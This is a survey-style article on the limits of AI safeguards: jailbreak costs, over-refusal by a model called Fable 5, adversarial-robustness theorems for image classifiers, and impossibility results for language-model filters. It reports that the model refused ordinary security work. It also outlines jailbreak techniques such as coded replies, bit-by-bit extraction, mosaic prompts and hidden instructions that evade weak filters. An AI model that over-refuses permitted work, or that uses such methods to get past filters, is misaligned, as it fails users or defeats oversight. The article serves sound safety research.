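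The effort an attack takes also has to be compared with the attacker's other options. Suppose a reader needs seven hours to trick the publisher's chatbot into naming the murderer. The reader could finish the novel in that time, so making the chatbot any harder to trick would achieve almost nothing.

An attacker seeking dangerous knowledge who would need $14,000 to break Fable 5 may likewise pay $58 to break Grok instead, if Grok is capable enough for the purpose. According to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, Anthropic expected other companies to release similarly capable models with weaker protections within six to twelve months. AISI therefore sees strong safeguards on the leading models as a way to give society time to prepare for when those abilities become cheap and widely available.

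A developer can make attacks harder by refusing more requests, so a trend toward harder attacks means little without the rate of over-refusal. IntelliNews' *Anthropic releases public version of its most powerful AI model* reports that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. Blocked requests usually go to Opus 4.8, which answers instead, so for many users this was a mild inconvenience. In tests with harmless questions on sensitive subjects, Fable 5 refused at most about 0.5%.

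Security specialists had a very different experience. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads a research team at IBM, complained that Fable 5 refused any request remotely connected with cybersecurity, even one to read a blog post. Another specialist said that asking it to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" in a post that Fortune (2026) quotes.

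Some of the strength that red teams measured in June therefore came from blocking harmless work. A useful test is whether the model stays hard to break as the developer removes those blocks. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocks by about 85%, while still barring sensitive work in areas such as virology. If experts need as long as before to break the looser version, most of the blocks added nothing to safety. If they break it much faster, some of the protection depended on refusing harmless requests.

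Franco's results are a first hint, though they cover many subjects besides biology. Fable 5 replied to 56% of the prompts from the program that tried many versions of a request, and Fable 5.1 replied to 76%. Among the prompts that got a reply, the attack succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1, so much of Fable 5's advantage came from declining to answer. When the attack was a single persuasive rewording, it succeeded on 0.7% of the prompts Fable 5 replied to and 9.5% of those Fable 5.1 replied to, so Fable 5 was also much better at answering safely.

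Developers can also reduce over-refusal by finding out who is asking. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it invited organisations that do defensive security or biomedical research to apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model without Fable's strong safeguards in those areas. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic had recently expanded the programmes that check such applicants. Checking applicants lets the company help professionals while keeping strict limits for everyone else, but an attacker may then find it easier to steal or fake an approved identity than to find a jailbreak.

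## Impossibility theorems for classifiers

Unlike a red team's results, a theorem can cover every possible classifier, but only where its assumptions hold. Most theorems about image classifiers make possibly false assumptions about images.

The theorems' conclusions also differ in strength. Some imply that no robust classifier exists, while others allow that one may exist but imply that it must be less accurate, much larger or very hard to find.

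### Why high dimensions help attackers

In 2018, several teams argued that adversarial examples follow from the geometry of spaces with many dimensions. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions, and an attacker moves that point a short distance. In many such spaces, almost every point lies close to any region that isn't extremely small. Mathematicians call this *concentration of measure*. If the images that a classifier gets wrong make up such a region, almost every image is close to an error.

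The effect is easiest to calculate for a standard Gaussian distribution, in which each number varies independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If a classifier makes errors with probability m, then the points within distance e of an error have a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) + e)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, explain that the formula describes the best case for the defender, in which all the errors lie beyond a flat boundary. Any other arrangement puts at least as many points within the attacker's reach.

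With 1% errors, Φ⁻¹(m) is −2.33, so the boundary is 2.33 from the centre. An attacker who can move a point by 2.33 can reach an error from at least half of all points, and one who can move it by 4.65 can do so from 99% of them. A typical point in 3,072 dimensions has a length of about √3,072, or 55, so 2.33 is about 4% of that length. The distance the attacker needs stays the same as the number of dimensions and the typical length grow, so for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, 2.33 would be 0.6% of the typical length.

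Making the classifier more accurate helps surprisingly little:

| Share of points the classifier gets wrong | Distance that reaches an error from half of all points | Share of a typical point's length in 3,072 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 4.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 6.7% |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 8.6% |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00 | 10.8% |

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proved a similar bound for an artificial task and compared it with trained networks. Each network had to tell whether a point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, both in 500 dimensions. One network made no errors on 20 million random points, but an attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random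 points were 1.25 apart. Where the team could measure error rates, three networks of very different designs were all about as robust as the bound allowed.

If photographs behaved like these spheres, a new network design could add robustness only by reducing ordinary errors. Detectors would also fail, because nothing would distinguish an adversarial example from any other error. This could explain why the detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke were vulnerable, but so could poor testing by the detectors' designers, which is a simpler explanation.

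*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extends the argument to every distribution with this kind of concentration. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of points wrong. Concentration implies that at least half of all points lie within a short distance of those errors. Applying the same property to that half shows that nearly all points are only a little further away. For example, if an input consists of n independent parts, an attacker needs to change only about √n of them to cause an error. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) strengthens this result by showing that an attacker can find such changes in polynomial time.

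### Classifiers that make no errors

If m is zero, the Gaussian bound is also zero, because there are no errors for the attacker to reach. Gilmer and colleagues found an error-free classifier for their spheres. Their network adds up weighted squares of its inputs, which suits it to measuring distance from the centre. Trained on unlimited fresh data, it learned a perfect solution and had no adversarial examples. Trained on only a million examples, it made no errors on 20 million random points but could still be attacked.

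The team also started the network at a perfect solution and kept training it. Adversarial examples reappeared within 1,000 steps because the training optimized the average loss rather than the worst case. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that produces a nearly perfect, robust classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data. The task that inspired the theorem therefore had a solution, although ordinary networks and training had failed to produce it.

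This way out is not much use for photographs, because even the best classifiers make some errors and some pictures have no clearly correct label. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, also proved a theorem that applies to perfect classifiers. They scaled each colour value to between 0 and 1, so that every image is a point in a cube with n dimensions. Suppose that a classifier assigns no more than half of the cube to some class. Then a random image from that class is either already misclassified or within distance ε of a point with a different label, with a probability of at least

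1 − U × exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

U is the highest density of the class anywhere in the cube, on a scale where images spread evenly throughout the cube have a density of 1. (The exponent here is the original one as corrected in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026.) For a class spread evenly over half of the cube, U is 2, and moving a distance of 1 is enough for at least 98.6% of its images. In 3,072 dimensions, opposite corners of the cube are about 55 apart.

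A perfect classifier can fail this test because the attack may change the true class of the image. If two classes together fill the cube, nearly every point is close to the border between them, and a small change can move it across to where the other label is correct. Gilmer and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the label is wrong for the *new* point, so a perfect classifier always passes their test. The two definitions agree only when small changes don't change the true class.

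The theorem is also much weaker in the most common test on CIFAR-10, where each number can change by at most 8 out of 255, so ε is about 0.03. For U = 2, the formula then gives a lower bound of −9 on the probability, which guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the question in their title is "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how one measures a change.

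### Measuring real images

Photographs are not Gaussian, and because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Prescott and colleagues proved a version of the formula that allows for this uneven variation. For straight-line distance, it replaces e with e/s, where s is the standard deviation in the direction in which the data vary most. If s is 10, an attacker may need to move a point by 23.3 instead of 2.33 to reach an error from half of all points.

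Gilmer and colleagues found that handwritten digits are stretched out in this way. They identified a region that contained 1% of the digits but was on average 6.59 away from a random digit. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors only 1.3 away. The geometry of the digits therefore allows much more robustness than the network had.

Later studies made the same comparison for CIFAR-10, using the cap of 8 on each number. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) looked for a region that contained at least 5% of the images and that an attacker could reach from as few others as possible. The best region they found and the images within reach of it made up 18% of the total, so a classifier that erred only in that region would have 82% robust accuracy. Prescott and colleagues searched more effectively and reduced the 18% to 6.3%, raising the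 possible robust accuracy to almost 94%. The record is still about 74%, so concentration of measure cannot explain most of the remaining failures.

These regions are hypothetical, and there may be no training method that produces a classifier that makes errors only there. In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, Zhang and Evans (2021) tried to make the estimate more realistic. They used labels that many people gave to the 10,000 test images, and found that robust classifiers tend to make errors on ambiguous images. They then searched only for regions at least as ambiguous as those images. For a classifier with 8% ordinary errors, this lowered the estimated limit from about 90% to 82%. The best classifier at the time had reached 66%. The search may have missed better regions, so the true limit could be higher.

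In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) assumed that a smooth function turns Gaussian random numbers into images, much as some image generators do. The images themselves need not be Gaussian. From this assumption they derived limits on the robustness of any classifier. The limits apply to the generated images, which Prescott and colleagues caution may differ from real ones.

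### When a robust classifier can exist

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class lies almost entirely within a tiny region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of input dimensions grows. This condition isn't sufficient, because two classes could occupy the same region. If the classes also lie far enough apart, a robust classifier exists, although the proof gives no general method for finding it.

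In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the first of these conditions on photographs of seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated images. They estimated the volume of a box around each class as e^(−λn), where n is the number of dimensions and a larger λ means a smaller box. For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96. These estimates are rough because the team had to add many altered copies of each picture to get enough data. But they imply such a high density U that the probability guaranteed by Shafahi and colleagues' theorem falls below zero.

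The team trained 192 networks, with and without defences, and found that higher-resolution images were harder to defend even though the theorem did not apply. When resolution rose from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, the average squared change per colour value needed to fool the most robust network on 90% of images fell about 6-fold for food and more than 20-fold for the AI-generated pictures. Forcing the network to give a particular wrong answer took larger changes, but the extra amount also shrank as resolution rose.

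The theorem's prediction was therefore right even though its assumption was wrong. This could be because some weaker geometric property of images has a similar effect, or because of how people build and train networks. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave the question open. They did not test whether the classes were far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist, a test they consider generally intractable for real images.

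Shafahi and colleagues showed experimentally that training alone can produce this pattern. They enlarged images of handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that this leaves the fundamental limits unchanged when the size of the attack is scaled to match. Ordinary networks still became far easier to fool on the larger digits, while networks with adversarial training behaved as the proof predicted.

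Some theorems concern the networks instead of the data. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that adversarial examples exist for a common type of image network with random parameters, and cites similar proofs for trained networks with two layers. Such theorems can explain why a familiar design keeps failing, but they do not show that a different design would also fail.

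### The trade-off between accuracy and robustness

Even if a robust classifier exists, it may have to be less accurate than a non-robust one. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which this is unavoidable. The classifier must decide whether the correct label is +1 or −1. One strong input equals the correct label 95% of the time. Another 10,000 weak inputs are almost useless individually. Each varies with a standard deviation of 1 around an average of 0.03 if the label is +1, or −0.03 if it is −1. Averaging them cancels out most of the noise, so the sign of their average is correct 99.9% of the time.

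Now suppose an attacker can change each input by 0.06. This can turn an average of 0.03 into −0.03, so a classifier that relies on the weak inputs will be wrong 99.9% of the time. A change of 0.06 cannot turn the strong input from +1 into −1. The defender can therefore have 99.9% accuracy with almost no robustness, or 95% accuracy that survives the attack.

A cleverer classifier cannot avoid the problem, because after the attack the weak inputs look exactly as they would if the opposite label were correct. If the strong input is right with probability p and the classifier gets a share δ of unaltered examples wrong, its robust accuracy is at most

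δ × p / (1 − p)

With p = 95% and δ = 1%, that is 19%.

The construction proves that some tasks have this trade-off, but it doesn't show that classifying photographs is one of them. It works because the most useful information is spread over inputs so weak that the attacker can reverse all of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, likewise states the result only for certain distributions.

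In reply, Yang and colleagues argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that the classes in real image sets are well separated. Suppose that any two images from different classes differ by more than 16 in at least one of their 3,072 numbers. An attacker who can change each number by at most 8 then can't turn both into the same image. A classifier could therefore correctly label every image and every permitted alteration of it, with no loss of accuracy. They reported that the gaps in standard image sets are wide enough for this.

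*Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) applied a test by Yang and colleagues to thirteen other data sets and found complete separation in only eight. In the other five, some examples had very similar features but different labels. Even for photographs, a gap between the classes in a collection does not guarantee a gap between them in all the images that a classifier will be given. The labels may also be wrong. Zhang and Evans found that about 400 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images seem to be mislabeled.

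Bunzel found that the gap in accuracy between robust and ordinary classifiers has narrowed over the years but not closed. Better training could not remove a trade-off built into the images, so at least part of the gap came from immature training methods, though it is unknown how much will remain as they improve.

### Classifiers that exist but are hard to find

A wide gap between classes guarantees that a robust classifier exists, but Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues proved in 2018 that finding one through training can be extremely hard. They constructed a task in which a simple rule correctly labels unaltered inputs, and a fairly small number of examples contains enough information to identify a robust classifier. Yet any algorithm that learns from approximate averages over the data, a broad type that includes many standard methods, would need an exponential amount of work to find one.

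A lack of data can also limit robustness. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues showed that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an ordinary one. The 2025 paper on random networks discusses this result alongside Bubeck's.

In these situations, a red team would break every trained classifier, just as it would if no robust classifier existed. If none exists, defenders have to change the goal, for instance by letting the system decline to label some images. If one exists but is hard to find, a better network design or more knowledge about the data might make the search feasible, as it did for the spheres.

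Nobody has shown that photographs resemble Bubeck's constructed task. The enormous amount of compute that Bartoldson and colleagues forecast for CIFAR-10 is consistent with computational hardness, but a new method could need far less.

Computational hardness can also help the defender. Shafahi and colleagues point out that adversarial examples might exist but take an attacker too long to find. Hardness does not give this protection wherever the fast attacks in *Computational Concentration of Measure* apply.

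### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in 2021 that robustness may also require a very large network. They measured robustness by the *Lipschitz constant*, the most that a network's output can change per unit of change in its input. A small constant means that the output is smooth, so a small attack cannot change it much. If a network with p parameters fits n noisy training examples of d numbers each more closely than the noise should allow, its Lipschitz constant must be at least about

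√(nd/p)

Keeping the Lipschitz constant small requires roughly n × d parameters, while fitting the examples takes only about n. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 numbers each, so a smooth fit would take about 154 million parameters instead of 50,000. With 1.5 million parameters, the Lipschitz constant would have to be about 10. These are rough estimates that ignore constant factors.

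The proof relies on concentration of measure. In a concentrated space, a smooth function has nearly the same value almost everywhere, so it is very unlikely to match the random noise in n labels. If its Lipschitz constant is L, the probability of a match is roughly e^(−nd/L²). Ignoring some less important factors, a network with p parameters can represent only about e^p meaningfully different functions. For one of them to fit the noise, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

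Researchers have since found out more about when the law holds:

- Bubeck and Sellke themselves constructed networks with three layers and unlimited parameter values that violate it. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves that common networks with two layers cannot escape in this way, apart from a logarithmic factor.
- Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, showed that the data can be less strongly concentrated than Bubeck and Sellke assumed. In some cases the bound becomes weaker.
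- *The Price of Robustness* (2026) develops a version for classifiers, which jump from one label to another and so have no useful Lipschitz constant of their own.

Without any assumption about concentration, the result is much weaker. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes a bound by Wu and colleagues that covers any data within a limited range and grows in proportion to n^(1/d). For CIFAR-10, 50,000^(1/3,072) is about 1.004, so the bound barely grows. The law's strong conclusion therefore depends on an assumption that is hard to check for photographs.

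Defenders have gained robustness on CIFAR-10 partly by using more parameters, which is consistent with the need for larger networks. But the law gives only a minimum size. Very large networks with ordinary training are still easy to fool, so extra parameters help only if training uses them to make the network smoother.

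## Impossibility theorems for language-model safeguards

Theorems about image classifiers mostly depend on a measure of distance between images. Text has no equally natural measure, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Researchers have therefore used other parts of mathematics, including probability, logic and cryptography, to prove impossibility theorems about language models.

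Four questions help to work out what such a theorem means for real safeguards:

- Do its assumptions hold for real systems?
- Would the same argument apply to a system that refuses everything?
- Does it prove only that a successful attack exists, or also that an attacker can find one?
- Which designs does it leave out?

A system that refuses every request is a good test for an impossibility theorem because we know that no jailbreak can work on it. An argument that implies otherwise must contain a mistake. A sound theorem has to assume that the system is useful, for instance that it answers most harmless requests.

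It also matters whether attackers can find the attack. An attack that exists is little help to them if finding it would take an impractical number of attempts.

### Bad behaviour that survives training

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of two imaginary models, one that behaves well and one that behaves badly. Safety training leaves the bad one with only a small weight, a. But a language model continues whatever text it receives, so a prompt that sounds like the bad model makes a bad continuation more likely. If each sentence of the prompt multiplies the odds of bad behaviour by e^b, then after n sentences the odds are

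a / (1 − a) × e^(bn)

Suppose that a is one in a million and b is 1, so that each sentence multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Sentences in the prompt | Chance of bad behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 0.015% |
| 10 | 2.2% |
| 14 | 55% |
| 19 | 99.4% |

The first few sentences make almost no difference, and then the behaviour changes quickly. Better safety training only delays this change. If training reduced a to one in a billion, the attacker would need just seven more sentences to reach 99%.

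Besides a small chance of harmful replies, the theorem requires two things. However long the prompt gets, sentences typical of the bad model must keep raising the odds by at least some minimum factor on average, and the bad model must keep behaving badly whatever the user writes. The theorem doesn't apply, for example, to a chatbot that ignores its users and gives a harmful reply at random one time in a million, because no prompt can make it misbehave more often. A useful chatbot does respond to its users, but it may not do so in a way that meets these conditions.

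The theorem does not apply to a system that refuses everything, because its *a* is zero. A filter can also reduce *a* to zero for anything it reliably recognises, such as the word "purple" in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. Training usually makes harmful replies rarer but not impossible.

Limiting the length of prompts also avoids the impossibility result. In the example, a limit of ten sentences would keep the chance of bad behaviour at about 2%, but it would also stop people from asking about long documents. Other measures only lengthen the prompt that is guaranteed to work. If the developer puts safety instructions at the start of every conversation, that prompt grows in proportion to the length of the instructions. If the system writes 1,000 replies and sends the best-behaved one, the attacker in the example needs about seven more sentences.

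The proof builds the harmful prompt from sentences produced by the bad part of the model, which nobody can separate from the rest. Wolf and colleagues made a substitute by training a copy of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, to show the opposite of a trait such as agreeableness. When they used its sentences as a prompt, the ordinary Llama 2 began to behave the same way after about three sentences, roughly as their formula predicted. They estimated that a was between one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion, and that b was between 5 and 20. An attacker with a similar substitute could therefore find such prompts, at least for this model. But the experiment tested personality and political opinions, which are probably easier to bring out than instructions for making a weapon.

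Wolf and colleagues also conjecture that safety training can help attackers in one respect. Their estimate of b was about five times higher for the safety-trained Llama 2 than for the version without that training. If training cut a from one in a thousand to one in a million but raised b from 0.2 to 1, the number of sentences needed to reach 99% would fall from 58 to 19.

Their theorems cover safeguards that consist of training and instructions. They do not cover separate filters, or methods that adjust the model's internal calculations while it runs. The team sees its results as a reason to develop these internal methods.

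### An impossibility result that led to a better defence

*Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) also assumes that the model can still produce harmful replies after training. It divides each prompt into a concept, such as "how to bake a cake", and a query, the way the user asks about it. The attacker can change the query but not the concept. For a harmful concept, the model assigns probabilities to n possible replies, and the attacker succeeds if the total probability of the harmful ones is above a chosen threshold.

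The theorem assumes that by changing the query, the attacker can shift these probabilities by a distance of up to ε. It then gives a lower bound on the chance that the attacker can jailbreak the model:

1 − g × (1 − Φ(c + ε√(n − 1)))

Φ is the normal probability function from the geometric theorems about images, and the argument here is similar to theirs. The number n is large when there are many possible replies, so even a small shift can move the model into the harmful region. The number c is larger when more of the possible replies are harmful. The number g measures how strongly training concentrates models in the region that the attacker cannot reach.

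The strength of the theorem's guarantee depends almost entirely on g. Suppose that about half of 101 possible replies are harmful, and that the attacker succeeds if the model gives one of them at least 10% of the time. The attacker then succeeds under nearly every way of dividing the probabilities among the replies. But developers don't choose the probabilities at random. If training always produced models that the attacker couldn't jailbreak, g would be so large that the bound would be zero or less and would guarantee nothing. The theorem therefore shows that jailbreaks are likely unless safety training works extremely well, which is what developers are trying to achieve.

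Su and colleagues exclude models that respond to every prompt the same way, so a system that refuses everything is not a counterexample. But they also assume that the attacker can find queries that shift the probabilities far enough, which is a large part of what a jailbreak is.

The theory did help them find a flaw in a standard training method. The method rewards a model for good replies and penalises it for moving too far from an earlier version of itself:

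reward − β × (distance from the earlier version's replies to the same prompt)

The penalty keeps the model from losing useful abilities, and β sets the penalty's strength. But when the prompt is harmful, the penalty also pulls the model towards the earlier version's harmful replies. For harmful prompts only, Su and colleagues instead kept the model close to the earlier version's replies to a safer prompt, which added a request to follow ethical standards.

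This change reduced the attacks' average success rate from 42.0% to 37.0% on one set of harmful requests and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another. It required no extra training compute, and the score on a helpfulness test fell only from 6.8 to 6.6 out of 10. The attacks still often worked, but some of their earlier success came from a flaw that the team could correct. Someone who knew only the theorem's name, "Jailbreak is unavoidable", might not have looked for that flaw.

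### Filters that judge what a text means

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that a filter that has to judge what a text means cannot reliably catch the harmful replies that training fails to remove.

Glukhov and colleagues begin with computer code. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it does a given thing, such as steal passwords. A filter that has to recognise malicious code will therefore make mistakes, as virus scanners do. They acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and handle texts of limited length.

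Rice's theorem rules out only perfect sorting. A filter that approved only programs it could prove harmless would block all malicious code, along with some useful programs. At the extreme, a filter could approve nothing. The theorem does not show how many useful programs the filter would have to block, which is what a developer needs to know.

Glukhov and colleagues therefore proved another theorem, for replies of limited length. A user can ask a model to write its reply in a secret code. A coded recipe for nerve gas is as dangerous as a plain one if the user can decode it, but a filter that does not know the code cannot recognise it. Any innocent text might be the coded form of a harmful one, so they conclude that the filter must allow either everything or nothing.

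This theorem relies on too broad a definition of impermissible output. Suppose a filter allows only the reply "Sorry". A user could have a code in which "Sorry" stands for a nerve gas recipe, so even this reply is impermissible under the definition. But anyone who could write that code would already have the recipe and would learn nothing from the reply. Glukhov and colleagues recognise that attackers usually don't know the forbidden text in advance and would have to use a general method such as encryption.

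A related attack avoids this problem. It needs two permitted replies, such as "yes" and "no", and a model that can convert text into binary digits. The user asks about one digit of the forbidden text at a time, and the model answers "yes" for 1 and "no" for 0. A filter that allows only one reply blocks this attack. Even with two replies, a text of 3,000 characters would take about 24,000 questions, and the model would have to base every answer on exactly the same text. The attack also fails if the filter on incoming messages blocks the questions.

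### Harm from harmless parts

Attackers can also divide a task into harmless pieces. Suppose the publisher's chatbot refuses to name the murderer but answers other questions about the plot. A reader could ask in separate conversations who owned the knife, who was in the greenhouse at nine and who had mud on their boots. Glukhov and colleagues call this a *mosaic prompt*. They note a similar case in Isaac Asimov's fiction, where several robots unknowingly poison a man because each follows an instruction that seems innocent.

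A filter that checks one conversation at a time cannot determine what the user will do with the answer. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that defending against mosaic prompts is futile in most cases. Blocking every possible piece would work, but it would make the system almost useless.

A mosaic prompt is easier to find than the secret codes because it needs no special ability from the model. But the attacker has to know which pieces to ask for and how to combine them. A chatbot that prints each letter of the alphabet provides all the pieces of every forbidden text, which helps nobody. How much a mosaic prompt helps depends on the task. A reader can easily combine three clues, but a beginner who asks for the separate steps of a difficult chemical process may not know which ones are missing.

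The results leave out several kinds of defence. Glukhov and colleagues did not analyse filters that use a model's internal signals. The theorem about secret codes does not apply to filters that examine the prompt and reply together, although the result about mosaic prompts still does. A developer can also look for suspicious patterns across all of a user's conversations, although an attacker may respond by opening more accounts.

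In the most restrictive design, users choose from a list of approved prompts and receive approved replies, so the developer could in principle check every combination. The publisher might accept a chatbot that answers only fifty questions about its novels, but few people would want a general assistant that worked this way. Glukhov and colleagues instead recommend methods from ordinary computer security, such as controlling which users and sources of text can access which tools and data.

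### Filters that are weaker than the model

Most filters are much smaller than the models they protect, because a large filter would make every reply slower and more expensive. The unfinished paper *Jailbreak Paradox* (Rao, Choudhury and Aditya, 2024) argues that a weaker model can never detect all the jailbreaks of a stronger one. For example, a filter that cannot process Tamil cannot recognize a harmful request in that language. In a test with three translated jailbreaks, Llama 2 classified none of the tested models' replies correctly. GPT-4o correctly classified all the replies from two weaker models but only one of its own three.

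A filter could still block every message in a language it can't interpret, such as Tamil. This would stop the attack but exclude everyone who writes in that language, so the example shows a drawback of weak filters and does not prove that they must fail.

Rao and colleagues also claim that for some models, no highly accurate jailbreak detector can exist. They imagine the most powerful model that anyone can jailbreak and add a detector to it. The result would be an even better model, which they call a contradiction. But if the detector were perfect, nobody could jailbreak the new model, so the old one could still be the most powerful model that anyone can jailbreak. The argument also assumes, without proof, that a most powerful jailbreakable model exists.

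Ball, Gluch and colleagues give a much more careful argument about weak filters in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), published in final form as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026). Their main theorem is that, for any source of varied, innocent prompts, there is a language model and a fast way to write harmful prompts for it such that no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

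The proof assumes that *time-lock puzzles* exist. These let someone hide a message quickly, but recovering it takes a set amount of computation, even with many computers. The model has enough time to recover a hidden request and the filter does not. Nobody has proved that such puzzles exist, but cryptographers have several promising designs, and much of modern cryptography relies on similar assumptions.

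The theorem requires the filter to accept innocent prompts with high probability, so a filter that refuses everything is not a counterexample. The innocent prompts must also be varied, so the theorem does not apply to a chatbot that accepts only fifty approved questions. The proof gives an efficient method for writing the harmful prompts, so the attacker does not have to search for them.

However, the theorem proves only that *some* model has this weakness. Ball and colleagues constructed one that finds and follows instructions hidden in its prompts. In the 2025 version, they acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived, but argue that someone who cannot inspect a model, such as an outside auditor, needs a filter that works regardless of what the model contains. They also warn that contrived weaknesses can turn out to be real. In 2016, attackers stole more than $60 million by exploiting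 a flaw that had once seemed purely theoretical in a program on the Ethereum blockchain.

An experiment by Ball and colleagues provides some support. They disguised known jailbreaks with simple codes and sent them to two small filters, Meta's Llama Guard (8 billion parameters) and Google's ShieldGemma (2 billion). Llama Guard missed 34% of the jailbreaks in plain text and 66% to 88% in code, depending on the code used. ShieldGemma missed 79% in plain text and 78% to 92% in code. The experiment shows that attackers can exploit a gap in ability, but not that every weaker filter has to fail.

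### How large the gap has to be

Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that any safety system that uses fewer computational resources than the model will always have vulnerabilities, but the theorem is narrower. In lecture notes from MIT (2026), the filter gets t^ε steps when the model gets t, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If t is a trillion and ε is one half, the filter gets only a million steps. The theorem does not cover a filter that always uses half as much computation as the model.

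If the filter is as strong as the model, it can recover the hidden request too, and the proof no longer works. Ball and colleagues respond that the developer would then need a way to make the filter safe. Anyone who had a trustworthy filter that powerful could also use it in place of the original model. These are real difficulties, but a filter has a simpler job because it only approves or blocks messages. A developer might be able to train a model to do that well without knowing how to make a general assistant safe. Running two models of the same size would roughly double the computation.

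A filter can avoid much of that computation by reusing calculations the model has already done, as the probe in Anthropic's newer classifiers does. The theorem covers only filters without access to the model's internals, so it does not apply to this probe, though that does not guarantee that the probe works. Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering requires access to a model's internals and that government auditors should have it.

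They also conclude that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability. Their theorem shows only that much weaker filters that cannot access the model's internals fail for some models, so a cheaper defence of another kind might still work.

A filter might also rewrite prompts instead of blocking them, to destroy any hidden request. Ball and colleagues prove that this can fail. Their proof relies on watermarks, which are hidden signals in a text. If a watermark can survive a certain kind of editing, a hidden request can survive it too. Nobody knows how to make a watermark that survives every edit, so the result covers only some rewriting filters.

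### Filters on a model's replies

A request that gets past a filter on prompts may still produce a reply that a second filter can recognise as harmful. Ball and colleagues point out that filtering replies is easy if the harm is easy to see. If a chatbot wrote bomb instructions in plain English, a filter on its replies could catch them however well the user had disguised the request.

The team's theorem about replies therefore concerns harm that is hard to see. The theorem states that, under similar assumptions, a model can produce harmful replies that no efficient filter can distinguish from innocent ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. Ball and colleagues imagine, for example, a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain customers.

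This theorem covers stronger filters than the theorem about prompts, but its assumptions fit fewer jailbreaks. In the proof, working out that a reply is harmful takes exponentially longer than running the model. That may reasonably describe a plan whose effects appear years later, but not a recipe that someone wants to read and use, because the user would have to do the same enormous calculation to recover the recipe. The theorem is therefore more relevant to people who let a powerful AI make plans for them than to a developer who wants to stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a bomb.

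### The proof from NIST

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, criticises the theorems by Wolf, Glukhov and their colleagues for depending on strong assumptions, and says his own proof assumes only that AI systems work by computation. His article appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, and the 2025 preprint contains the full proof.

The preprint adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. The idea resembles an old puzzle about "the smallest number that nobody can define in fewer than twenty words". That phrase has only twelve words, so it seems to define a number that nobody can define in fewer than twenty.

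Vassilev considers a policy that blocks certain prompts. There are infinitely many of them, because adding a harmless sentence about the weather to a blocked prompt produces a longer prompt that the policy should also block. A checker accepts a statement only if it receives a valid proof of it. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Choose a number n. For a blocked prompt x, consider the statement that every algorithm that outputs x is longer than n.
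2. Only finitely many algorithms have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many blocked prompts.
3. Write a program that goes through all the blocked prompts and all possible proofs, from shortest to longest. As soon as the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some x, the program outputs x and stops.
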